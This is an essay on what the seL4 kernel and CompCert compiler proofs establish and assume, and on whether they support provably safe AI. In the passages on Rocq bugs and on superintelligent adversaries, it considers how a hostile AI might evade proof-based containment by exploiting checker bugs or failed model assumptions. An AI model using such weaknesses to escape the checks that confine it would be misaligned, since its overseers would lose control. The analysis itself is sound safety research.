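# seL4 and CompCert: what two verified programs show about provably safe AI

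## What was proved about seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost layer of software on a computer. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written in the C language into instructions for a processor. Each comes with a machine-checked mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished the first seL4 proof in 2009, and Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA published the main papers on CompCert in the same year. Both projects now figure in a debate about artificial intelligence. Advocates of provably safe AI, the proposal that powerful AI and the infrastructure around it should run only with checked proofs of safety, treat them as evidence that such guarantees are attainable. Critics point to the same projects' assumptions, cost and small size. Either reading depends on what exactly the proofs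 cover.

### A one-line program and its proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a stated specification. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must and must not do. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010), in the journal version of *seL4*, show how this differs from testing with one line of C, in which x, y and z are whole numbers:

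`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

The line divides the smaller number by the larger. Two tests (x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16) take both branches and so reach full coverage by the usual measure. Yet the program divides by zero when one number is 0 and the other is −1. The article does not mention another fault, which occurs when one number is −1 and the other is −2,147,483,648, the lowest value a 32-bit integer can take. The quotient is then one more than the type can hold, and the C standard leaves the result undefined.

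A specification for this line might require that, for all x and y of at least 1, the line finishes without error and leaves in z the smaller number divided by the larger, rounded down. Verifying the line requires proving before each division that the divisor is not zero and that the quotient fits. If the specification omits "of at least 1", the proof fails because x < y does not imply that y is nonzero, and the failed step shows where the bug is. With that condition included, a single proof covers all of the roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ permitted pairs of inputs, but any code that uses the line must guarantee that both numbers are positive.

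A person can do this on paper for one line, but for thousands of lines people write the proof in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that checks every step. The seL4 team uses Isabelle/HOL, and Leroy uses Rocq. A bug in the proof assistant could in principle let a false proof through, but the part of Isabelle that checks proofs is small, and Klein and colleagues estimate that an independent checker would take a few hundred lines of code.

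### The seL4 proof

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where no other software can contain its faults. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, while seL4 has ten to twelve thousand. seL4 is smaller because it is a microkernel, which keeps in privileged mode only what cannot work anywhere else. It runs threads, sets up the address spaces that determine which memory each program can reach, passes messages between programs and handles interrupts. File systems, network code and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Every access requires a capability, a token that identifies an object and grants rights to it, so a program cannot access a region of memory without a capability for it.

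In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the seL4 kernel is functionally correct, meaning that its specification allows everything the code does. They used three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last.

1. The abstract specification describes what each operation does and leaves open how. Its scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.
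2. The executable specification settles the method. The team first wrote a working prototype in the language Haskell, ran real user programs on it in a simulator, and then translated it automatically into Isabelle. Its scheduler searches queues in order of priority and takes turns within each priority.
3. The C code does the same with pointers and packed bits. The team wrote it by hand, because an automatic translation would have cost too much speed.

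The link between one level and the next is refinement, a proof that every behaviour of the detailed model is permitted by the more abstract one. To establish it, the team defined a relation R that pairs each concrete state s with an abstract state σ; a linked list in memory, for instance, might stand for a set. They then had to show, for every step the concrete machine can take:

R(s, σ) and s → s′ ⟹ there is some σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(s′, σ′)

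If the two machines start in matching states and the concrete one takes a step, the abstract one has a permitted step that makes them match again. For example, when the C scheduler chooses the highest-priority thread, the abstract scheduler could have chosen that thread too. The abstract machine may have other permitted steps that the C code never uses. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Since refinement is transitive, the C code refines the abstract specification.

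Most of the work in the seL4 proof went into invariants, which are facts that hold in every state the kernel can reach. One of the roughly 80 invariants is that if an object is in use anywhere, a capability covering it sits in the right place in a certain tree. The kernel can therefore compare neighbouring pointers, instead of searching the whole system, to check whether anything still refers to a block of memory. Such an invariant takes a lot of work because every other operation in the kernel has to preserve it too.

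The team also designed the kernel to suit the proof. It verified a single-processor version, kept interrupts off during most kernel operations, and avoided some C features, including `goto` and calls through function pointers. User programs had no such restrictions. The model lets them change any memory they can access in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

If the proof's assumptions hold, it rules out whole classes of bugs. The kernel never reads or writes past the end of an array, follows a null pointer, divides by zero or overflows an integer. An attacker cannot inject code into it. Every system call finishes, and no argument, however malformed, can crash the kernel. Such faults are common in C code. Verifying the C code against the executable specification exposed 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and static analysis had caught only 16. Most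 were typos or misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge the proof's limits. A bad driver can still hang the system around the kernel. They also write in the 2010 article that the proof does not make seL4 "secure for all purposes", because security needs its own definition and depends on the application.

### What the proof assumed

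Anything that must be right for a proof to hold in practice, but that the proof takes for granted, belongs to the trusted base. For seL4 in 2009 it had four main parts:

- the compiler, which was GCC, a large and unverified program. The team assumed both that GCC translates correctly and that it reads the C language as their formal model does;
- about 600 lines of assembly code, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel and manage the processor's caches;
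- the hardware;
- the boot code, some 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its starting state.

The proof covers about 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C and leaves out the boot code. The team proved that the kernel properly manages virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that separates programs from one another, for user programs. For virtual memory's effect on the kernel's own memory accesses, the team worked out the necessary conditions by hand and proved each one, but Isabelle could not check that the list was complete. The seL4 Foundation, in *What the Proofs Assume*, asks readers to trust the team on that point. It also warns that some devices write to memory directly and could overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need to be verified separately.

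The Foundation argues that stating assumptions is a strength because it narrows the search for faults from thousands of lines to a short list. This is a fair point, but the items on the list are not small. A modern processor is far more complicated than seL4, and the proof guarantees nothing if the chip misbehaves.

### Security proofs and the state of seL4 in 2026

Functional correctness shows that the code matches the specification, but the specification can still permit something undesirable, so the next step was to prove security properties of the specification itself. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* distinguishes integrity (a program cannot modify data without authorisation), availability (it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources) and confidentiality (it cannot learn another program's information without authorisation). *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy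 Systems, dates the integrity paper to 2011 and the paper on information flow, which underlies confidentiality, to 2013. Because the C code refines the specification, these results also hold for the code.

seL4's integrity and confidentiality proofs hold only for a correctly configured system. Integrity fails if the designer gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory. The confidentiality proof covers leaks between "domains", groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate time slots, but not leaks through timing. Until recently it also required developers to fix the timetable for those slots when they built the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company that several of the original verifiers now run or work for, reported on 1 June that it had implemented and verified a way to switch between timetables while the system runs.

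Two larger results came later that year. On 29 June, Proofcraft announced a proof of functional correctness for the mixed-criticality configuration on RISC-V, an open processor design. That configuration lets urgent tasks, such as a car's control loop, share a processor with less important ones under strict time limits, and it required extensive changes to the kernel. A proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm followed on 21 August, completing the set of security proofs for that architecture. The table combines these announcements with the seL4 Foundation's earlier list in *Verified Configurations* and the binary-level work described at the end of this section.

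| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes (2024) | yes (2025) | yes (August 2026) | none listed |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes (June 2026) | none listed | none listed | none listed |

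The claim that seL4 is verified applies only to particular configurations, all of which run on a single processor core. Work is under way on a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

### CompCert and semantic preservation

The worst compiler bugs silently produce a faulty executable from a correct source program. This hardly matters for most software, because the programmer's own mistakes are far more numerous. It matters a great deal once someone has proved the source code correct, because a compiler bug can still make the executable violate what was proved. Leroy (2009) addressed this directly in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* by proving the compiler itself correct.

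CompCert compiles a program in a series of passes, each of which translates it into a slightly lower-level language. The 2009 version used 14 passes and eight intermediate languages to turn a large subset of C into PowerPC assembly code. The first passes make explicit what C leaves implicit, such as type conversions. The middle ones choose machine instructions and optimise the code, for example by computing constant expressions in advance. The last ones assign values to the processor's registers, lay out memory for function calls and emit assembly code. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes the second half of this series in detail. According to the current manual, CompCert now has 15 passes and can also target Arm, x86 and RISC-V.

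Leroy describes CompCert's compilation techniques as textbook material from the early 1990s. The novelty is that every language in the chain has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each program does, and every pass has a proof that it preserves the program's meaning. Two correct passes run in sequence are also correct together, so the separate proofs combine into one theorem about the whole chain.

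Register allocation shows what such a proof involves. Before this pass, a program can use any number of temporary variables; afterwards it can use only a few hardware registers and some slots in memory. The pass assigns each variable r a location φ(r), and two variables can share a location if the program never needs both at once. Leroy requires r and φ(r) to hold the same value only while r is "live", meaning that the program may still read its current value, because requiring it at all times would rule out sharing. He then shows that every instruction keeps this condition true. The algorithm that chooses φ is hard to prove correct, so Leroy left it unverified and instead proved a simple checker correct. If the checker finds a conflict in the proposed assignment, compilation stops.

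The overall theorem needs some notation. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled code, and S ⇓ B for "running S can produce behaviour B". A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. S is safe if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. Semantic preservation is then:

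Comp(S) = OK(C) and S safe ⟹ for every B, if C ⇓ B then S ⇓ B

If the compiler accepts a source program S and produces compiled code C, and S never does anything undefined, then whatever C does is something S could have done. Leroy did not require S and C to have the same set of behaviours, because the C language lets a compiler choose among several orders of evaluation, so the compiled code may have fewer possible behaviours than its source.

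Leroy's proof runs in the opposite direction, from source to compiled code:

Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B and B does not go wrong ⟹ C ⇓ B

This version is easier to prove because the proof can follow the execution of S step by step. The two versions are equivalent when both languages are deterministic, as they were in the 2009 work. Each program then has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, so if C has the behaviour of S, it can have no other. Later versions of CompCert also handle the freedom that the C language allows in order of evaluation. In CompCert's *Module Compiler*, the file that contains the final theorem, the proof first goes forward through the passes and then uses the determinism of assembly code to derive the result in the other direction.

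It follows that if someone has proved that every behaviour of S satisfies a specification that excludes going wrong, then every behaviour of C satisfies it too. This guarantee depends on S being safe. In the one-line program above, for example, the source goes wrong when y = 0 and x = −1, so the theorem does not constrain what the executable does from that point on. The executable might crash, or it might carry on if the optimiser has removed a division whose result is unused. CompCert therefore prevents the compiler from adding faults to a sound program, but it cannot correct faults already in the source.

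The theorem also doesn't cover programs that CompCert rejects. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The definition of behaviour excludes running time and memory use.

According to the CompCert manual, about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms have proofs, including all the optimisations and all of code generation. Since 2009 the project has also verified the parser, which reads the program text. The preprocessor, which expands abbreviations in the text before parsing, is still unverified. So are type-checking, some early simplifications, and the assembler and linker that turn assembly code into a finished executable. Users must also trust Rocq itself and the tools that convert the verified compiler from Rocq into a program that runs. Leroy considered the formal semantics of C and of assembly the most delicate part of what users must trust. If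 CompCert's definition of C differs from what programmers mean by C, the proof remains valid but the executable may not behave as they expect.

### From verified C to a verified binary

The seL4 proof of 2009 covered C code and assumed a correct compiler, and CompCert is a compiler with a proof of correctness. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, tried compiling seL4 with CompCert but found the result unsatisfactory, because each project had written its own formal definition of C and nobody had shown that the two agree. The definitions were most likely to differ where a kernel deliberately breaks the C standard to control the hardware. Proving that they agree would have been hard, because seL4's definition is written in Isabelle/HOL and CompCert's in Rocq, which rest on different logics.

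Sewell and colleagues kept GCC and checked the binary it produced. They started from the same formal model of the C code that the 2009 proof had used, and translated the binary back into logic using a detailed formal model of the Arm instruction set. They then converted both into a simple common language of flow graphs and used automatic solvers to try to prove, function by function, that the binary does only what the C code allows. This method requires GCC to have translated this one program in the sense that the kernel proof assumed, regardless of whether GCC has bugs in general or follows the C standard.

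At GCC's first level of optimisation, the method succeeded for 234 of 260 functions. Of the other 26, 21 consisted of direct hardware operations that the original proof had also left out, three were start-up functions with nested loops, and two belonged to an optional shortcut for speed. The check covered every function in the earlier proof. At the second level, which seL4 normally uses, the method succeeded for only 145 of 225 functions. Most of the failures occurred because the solvers could not handle GCC's rearrangement of loops or because hardware operations were mixed into other functions. Using the first level instead makes system calls 15 to 20 per cent slower. The team found no compiler bugs, but it did find several small mismatches between GCC's treatment of C and the model's, which it removed by adjusting the model and a few lines of the kernel.

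The proof for that configuration therefore no longer required trust in the compiler, but it did require trust in the solvers and the model of the Arm instruction set. Heiser announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), although the seL4 Foundation's configuration list still records binary correctness only for 32-bit Arm. Neither source reports a binary proof for 64-bit Arm, so the confidentiality result of August 2026 appears to extend only to the C code and to depend on an unverified compiler, as the 2009 proof did.

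## The case that they show guarantees are attainable

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way for people to keep control of an AI more intelligent than they are. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks, and they assume that some of it will be hostile or in hostile hands. Developers now test their models for dangerous behaviour and train them towards human preferences. Tegmark and Omohundro think both are worth doing but inadequate, since tests cannot show that no problems remain. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, and an AI cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk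 published that December, added that harm from a superintelligent adversary has to be made impossible, because trying to prevent it is not enough.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

The argument depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each symbol had two possible values, there would be 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, strings of length 40. A good guess at an intermediate step could replace that search with two searches for strings of length 20, which cover only about 2.1 million candidates in total. Checking requires no search, because a program reads the proof once and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The checker for Metamath, another proof assistant, is about 300 lines of Python, close to what the seL4 team estimated for an independent checker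 of Isabelle's proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose that AI write the program and find the proof, and that a small checker written by people accept or reject the proof. People need to understand only the specification and the checker. They don't have to understand the AI, follow its proof or trust its motives, because the checker rejects a false proof regardless of why the AI produced it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, makes the same point about small checkers.

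The seL4 proof assumed that more components were correct, including the compiler and the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would prove those parts correct too, down to tamper-resistant chips that run only proved programs.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing short of proof will do. Gödel's completeness theorem says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find that way. The inference is sound for a finite machine, since checking every state would settle the question, but it puts no limit on the proof's length. A machine with a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, which is too many to check one by one. A useful guarantee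 needs a proof short enough to find and store. seL4 and CompCert show that such proofs exist for at least some programs that people want to use.

### Proof-carrying code in place of neural networks

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in a 1998 thesis, applies the same division of labour to distributing software. The recipient sets a specification, the producer sends a program with a proof that it meets the specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. For a program containing the division line discussed above, the proof might show that the divisor is never zero. If someone alters the program in transit, the check will normally fail. If it passes, the altered program also meets the specification. The recipient doesn't have to trust the producer, which is why the method appeals to people who expect the producer to be an AI.

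Necula's early applications concerned modest properties such as type safety, which rules out certain misuses of data. Tegmark and Omohundro expect machine learning to find proofs of much stronger properties. In their plan, people write the specifications with AI's help, AI discovers the algorithms and turns them into proof-carrying code, and a worldwide standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to run only this code. A DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. An operating system could check each program once and remember the result, so the checks would slow it only slightly.

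Under this plan, the powerful systems that people finally deploy would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. The paper calls this part of the plan controversial. It argues that the advantage of neural networks lies in learning. Training can adjust a network's numbers by small amounts and measure which direction improves the result, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code might run it just as efficiently.

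Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to get that code. An AI could write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down the laws by which objects fall. Or a second AI could extract the algorithms from the first one's network, which would extend mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. They concede that the first way may require an AI already at the level of AGI, and so may come too late. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark still presents AI-written verified code as the alternative to deploying powerful networks directly.

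### What the advocates say about seL4 and CompCert

In making this argument, Tegmark and Omohundro say little about existing verified software. They mention seL4 in one sentence, as an example of the "entire formal operating systems" that people have built and proved "with gargantuan effort". They then say that AI must build such systems "rapidly and at scale" for provably safe infrastructure to solve the AGI safety problem. They do not describe what the seL4 proof covers or assumes, and they do not mention CompCert. Calling seL4 an entire operating system is also a slight overstatement, because it is a kernel and its proof does not cover the rest of an operating system.

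Advocates of provably safe AI use seL4 to show that formal verification is possible but too slow for people to do alone. A critic who points out how much labour seL4 took is therefore making a point they already accept. The two sides disagree about whether AI will remove that obstacle.

The two main sequels do not use the precedents either, and neither names seL4 or CompCert. Dalrymple and colleagues list, among problems for future work, translating a program from one language to another with a proof that its function is unchanged, and they report that researchers have solved only simple instances. CompCert has done something very close to this since 2009, translating C into assembly code. In the 2024 post *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro give Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, as their example of a well-developed tool. They expect AI to replace today's flawed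 code with proved code.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe a project on secure vehicles at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was "crucial" to DARPA's decision to fund the project, because it gave grounds for thinking that the project might succeed. DARPA inferred that if people can verify a kernel and a compiler, they may be able to secure a drone. This inference is much like the one about AI, but narrower.

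Neither inference is worth much if the proofs fail in use. Researchers have tested CompCert and seL4 in ways that could have embarrassed them.

### Six CPU-years of random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports a three-year search for compiler bugs using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version produced a different checksum from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

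The method works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where it may choose among several options. Csmith had to avoid all undefined behaviour, and any unspecified behaviour that could affect the output. It analysed each program while generating it, discarded unsafe fragments and added checks, for example to keep arithmetic from overflowing. The team also tuned Csmith to stress the "middle end" of compilers, the part that transforms and optimises a program after reading it and before producing machine instructions.

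Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 were in GCC, whose developers gave 25 of the 79 their highest priority. Every compiler crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for at least one. One version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 incorrectly, so that 1 was treated as larger.

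CompCert was among the 11, and it did not escape. Version 1.6 mishandled this function:

`int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

The expression in brackets equals 0 or 1, and −1 is less than either, so the function should always return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0 because the compiler failed to treat the comparison as signed. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part of the compiler to cover the type conversions involved.

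Two further bugs concerned the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction with the offset −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number below −32,768. The model left out this limit on the assumption that the assembler would catch such errors, which it did. The team also found a handful of crashes.

Testing with Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle end, although it found them in the middle end of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors of any kind, after about six years of processor time. The faults found earlier in CompCert were in parts that its proof either left out or assumed to be correct.

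CompCert's simplicity is unlikely to explain all of this success. It optimises less than GCC and LLVM do, which leaves fewer places for bugs, but Csmith found two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM that appeared even with optimisation switched off. Csmith also left parts of C untested, including floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory allocation. Ordinary engineering can also make a compiler very reliable. The newest version of LLVM in the study produced wrong code for only about two of a million random programs, and by July 2019 a further million, run overnight, exposed no fault in LLVM. But LLVM reached that state after hundreds of bug reports, while CompCert's verified passes had no such bugs for Csmith to find.

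Testing remains useful for a verified compiler because it can expose errors in what the proof assumes. Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later resumed testing CompCert. He wrote that anyone who wants confidence in it must either examine details such as its formal models of C and x86 processors or find another method, such as comparing its output with that of other compilers.

### A helicopter, a quadcopter and a red team

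DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested seL4 by hiring a "red team" of professional penetration testers to try to break in. Its aerial vehicles were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. DARPA assumed that an attacker would know everything about the design and source code but could not touch the vehicle, and that the hardware worked correctly.

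The red team began with the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them in six weeks. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of its flight.

In the first phase of the programme, engineers rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, largely in a new language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the aircraft discards any malformed or unauthenticated message. After another six weeks with the full source code, the red team could not break in. According to Fisher and colleagues, this version ran an operating system called eChronos rather than seL4, so the result is evidence for the approach in general and not for the seL4 proof.

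seL4 came in during the second phase. The engineers gave the quadcopter two computers, one to keep it stable and the other to handle its mission and its communications. On the mission computer, seL4 separated two partitions. One held the verified, security-critical code, including the link to the ground station. The other ran Linux and an unverified program that processed camera images, to imitate the older software that real vehicles carry. Boeing arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way.

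This time the red team received the source code and root access to the Linux partition, so it started with full control of the unverified part of the system. After six weeks it had not broken in from outside, escaped from the partition or disrupted the operation of either vehicle. In one test it attacked from the Linux partition while the quadcopter was in the air. The attack destroyed the camera program, but every function needed for flight kept working. In the helicopter's flight test, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

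The escape test is good but limited evidence for what the seL4 proof guarantees about malicious programs. One team tried for six weeks, and Fisher and colleagues, who report the outcome, were part of the programme. Nobody put an unverified kernel through the same test, so the results cannot show how much of the protection came from the proof and how much from the partitions. DARPA ruled out attacks that exploit the hardware, which the proof does not cover either. The programme also provides no further evidence about CompCert, which helped persuade DARPA to pay for HACMS, because Fisher and colleagues do not describe any vehicle software compiled with it.

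### Software designed to be proved

seL4 and CompCert show that useful software can be proved correct, which people used to doubt. A single example would have been enough to show this. By 2017, Fisher and colleagues could also list verified file systems, cryptographic code, a web browser and a garbage collector (a program that reclaims unused memory), though with somewhat limited functions.

These examples cannot establish the much stronger claim that people can verify whatever software they need, because their makers chose what to verify and built it to suit the proof. The seL4 team kept its kernel small and simple, and CompCert's separate passes let Leroy prove it piece by piece. Drawing on this experience, Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. They also recommend verifying only the parts on which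 security depends. They say the most demanding methods are limited to programs of around 100,000 lines.

Omohundro argues that engineers can design systems from the start so that their safety is provable, as the makers of seL4 and CompCert did, and can avoid designs they can't prove safe. Critics sometimes object that verification is impossible in general, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. He accepts that premise but replies that nobody needs to verify software in general. The 2023 paper had already recommended writing code and proof together.

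This argument successfully answers the objection that guarantees are impossible. It is also persuasive for the infrastructure around AI, such as kernels, login systems and the software that controls laboratory machines. Engineers can write these from scratch, and HACMS showed that they need not replace everything, since a verified kernel can confine an unverified Linux system.

The case is less persuasive for the AI itself. The seL4 team could design for proof because it understood what a kernel has to do. Training produces the internal workings of a neural network, so nobody designs them in that sense. To design a verifiable replacement, someone would first have to work out what the network has learned. Neither seL4 nor CompCert offers an example of that, because their teams started from algorithms that people already knew.

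The two precedents offer a model for a less ambitious arrangement in which the AI stays a neural network and a verified program checks what it proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, since they do not require anyone to be able to interpret the AI if a verifier can establish that its output is safe. CompCert's register allocator works on the same principle, with an unverified algorithm and a verified checker. HACMS later did something similar with a helicopter. Engineers gave it a proved "geofence", a monitor that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area, and used seL4 to protect the monitor from tampering. In a demonstration, neither malware from a disloyal mechanic nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave its zone. Engineers could state the rule for each checker exactly. Two variables that are needed at the same time must not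 overwrite each other, and the aircraft must stay inside a boundary on a map.

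## The case that the guarantees stop short of AI safety

Critics of provably safe AI argue that seL4 and CompCert offer no help with stating a rule like "do not harm people", which is much harder to state than the rules behind CompCert's register checker and the helicopter's geofence. Their objection is about the specification gap, the difference between the proved property and the outcome people want. A specification can leave out something people care about, and the model behind a proof can leave out something about the real machine. Both have happened with seL4 and CompCert, even though their teams had designed the software themselves.

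### Leaks through timing

seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks. One source of these leaks is the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and that programs share. Suppose a spy program fills part of the cache with its own data, and then another program uses the same part and pushes some of that data out. When the spy runs again and times its own reads, the slow ones reveal which part of the cache the other program used. Information leaks even though each program reads only its own memory, and so the kernel has enforced every rule in its specification.

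The Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, use this kind of leak to extract secrets. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, illustrate the problem with a fragment of C:

`if (i < ARRAY_LEN) { r = a[i]; }`

The test prevents the program from reading past the end of the array `a`. But many processors predict the result of this kind of test and start the read before the test finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the value, but the read leaves a trace in the cache. Before 2018, someone could have built a reasonable model of the cache and proved that this code affects only the parts that hold `i`, `r` and `a`. The proof would have been valid, but its conclusion would have been false for many real processors. Murray and van Oorschot add that a model corrected for Spectre might still omit some other feature of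 the hardware.

Ge, Yarom and colleagues wrote in *Time Protection* (2018) that seL4's proofs had solved the problem of isolating programs in space, but that nobody had yet isolated them in time. They modified seL4 to give each program its own share of the larger caches and to clear the smaller ones at every switch. The kernel then waits until a fixed moment before starting the next program, so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. Their measurements showed that this works as far as the hardware allows. According to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026), the x86 and Arm processors that Ge and colleagues tested had no instruction for clearing some of the shared state, so they could not close certain leaks. An experimental RISC-V processor now has the missing instructions.

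The proof that this method works is unfinished. Sison reported in a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, that the team first tried to record every address the kernel touches. This broke the existing proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those the team had already repaired. The team now aims to prove instead that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. More than eight years after Spectre, the gap is narrowing only for processors whose makers add special hardware.

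### The fine print of a security proof

A 2013 paper on information flow in seL4, by Toby Murray and colleagues, warned that a processor might have registers that the kernel never reads. If the kernel failed to clear them when switching between programs, they could carry a secret signal even though the proof might still hold. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the Arm platform for which the team had verified seL4. One instruction on that processor sets a flag when a program begins an indivisible update to memory, and another tests the flag before completing the update. Because seL4 did not clear the flag, one program could have signalled to the next by setting it or leaving it alone. The proof's model of the processor omitted the flag because the kernel never used it.

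The specification can also fall short of what programmers expect. They learn what seL4's system calls do from its reference manual, but nobody has fully proved that the abstract specification guarantees the behavior the manual describes. For example, one call makes a program wait until another program signals it. Any number of unrelated events may happen while it waits, and a proof has to show that none of them affects the result. Sison reports that such proofs are almost complete for a few cases.

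Murray and van Oorschot conclude that a proof is a deduction about a model, whereas the claim that a real system is secure is empirical. They cite "row-hammer" attacks, in which a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Such an attack does not refute the proof, because the proof assumed that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. Experts understand "secure" to mean secure against an attacker with specified powers, but most people take it to mean secure against every attack. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" and "bug free". Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

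The proof's conditions can also restrict how people use the system. The information-flow theorem applies only if device interrupts are off, so drivers must repeatedly check their devices for new events. As of 2018, nobody had proved a version for users who want interrupts on and care only about isolating memory.

Murray and van Oorschot still value proofs. They expect some protection to remain when one assumption fails, but they leave open how much. For instance, the flag that Lyons found could carry a signal but did not let one program overwrite another's memory. Partial protection is useful in an ordinary product, but less so against a superintelligent adversary, which would search for the assumption that fails.

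### Errors in what CompCert takes for granted

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code despite its proof. None of the bugs it describes was in the verified parts, and most were in the unverified last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. CompCert printed some instructions that compute a × b + c with their arguments in the wrong order. On four processor families, a faulty test in its routine for copying blocks of memory made it emit wrong code without warning.

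Other errors were in the formal description of the processor. Some of CompCert's internal instructions expand into several real ones, which may overwrite registers, and the description must list every register affected. The list was incomplete for three processor families. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert kept nothing it needed in the missing registers. But one of them held the return address, where execution resumes after a function finishes. Many compilers save time by leaving the address in that register during short functions. Someone could have added this optimisation to CompCert and proved it correct with every step valid, and the compiled program would still have jumped to the wrong place.

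Monniaux and Boulmé trace most of these bugs to ordinary mistakes that systematic testing could catch. They also say that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers. The bugs are therefore a poor reason to give up on proving compilers correct.

Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, the proof assistant behind CompCert, and at least one allowed a user to prove a false statement. Monniaux and Boulmé consider the danger slight because CompCert's developers would not exploit such a bug on purpose and are very unlikely to do so by accident. This reassurance does not carry over to AI, because a hostile AI might exploit a bug on purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan therefore depends on the proof checker being small enough for people to get right.

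### Memory permissions and DNA sequences

These faults all arose inside computers, where engineers can add a missing flag or register to the model. Andrew Dickson, a critic of provably safe AI, argued in 2024 that the gap between model and reality is far wider outside computers, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and AI acts on the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check part of the landing system's design for every permitted input. The check did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to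 about 40 per cent.

The difference is clearest when two specifications stand side by side. A simplified version of seL4's rule about memory is:

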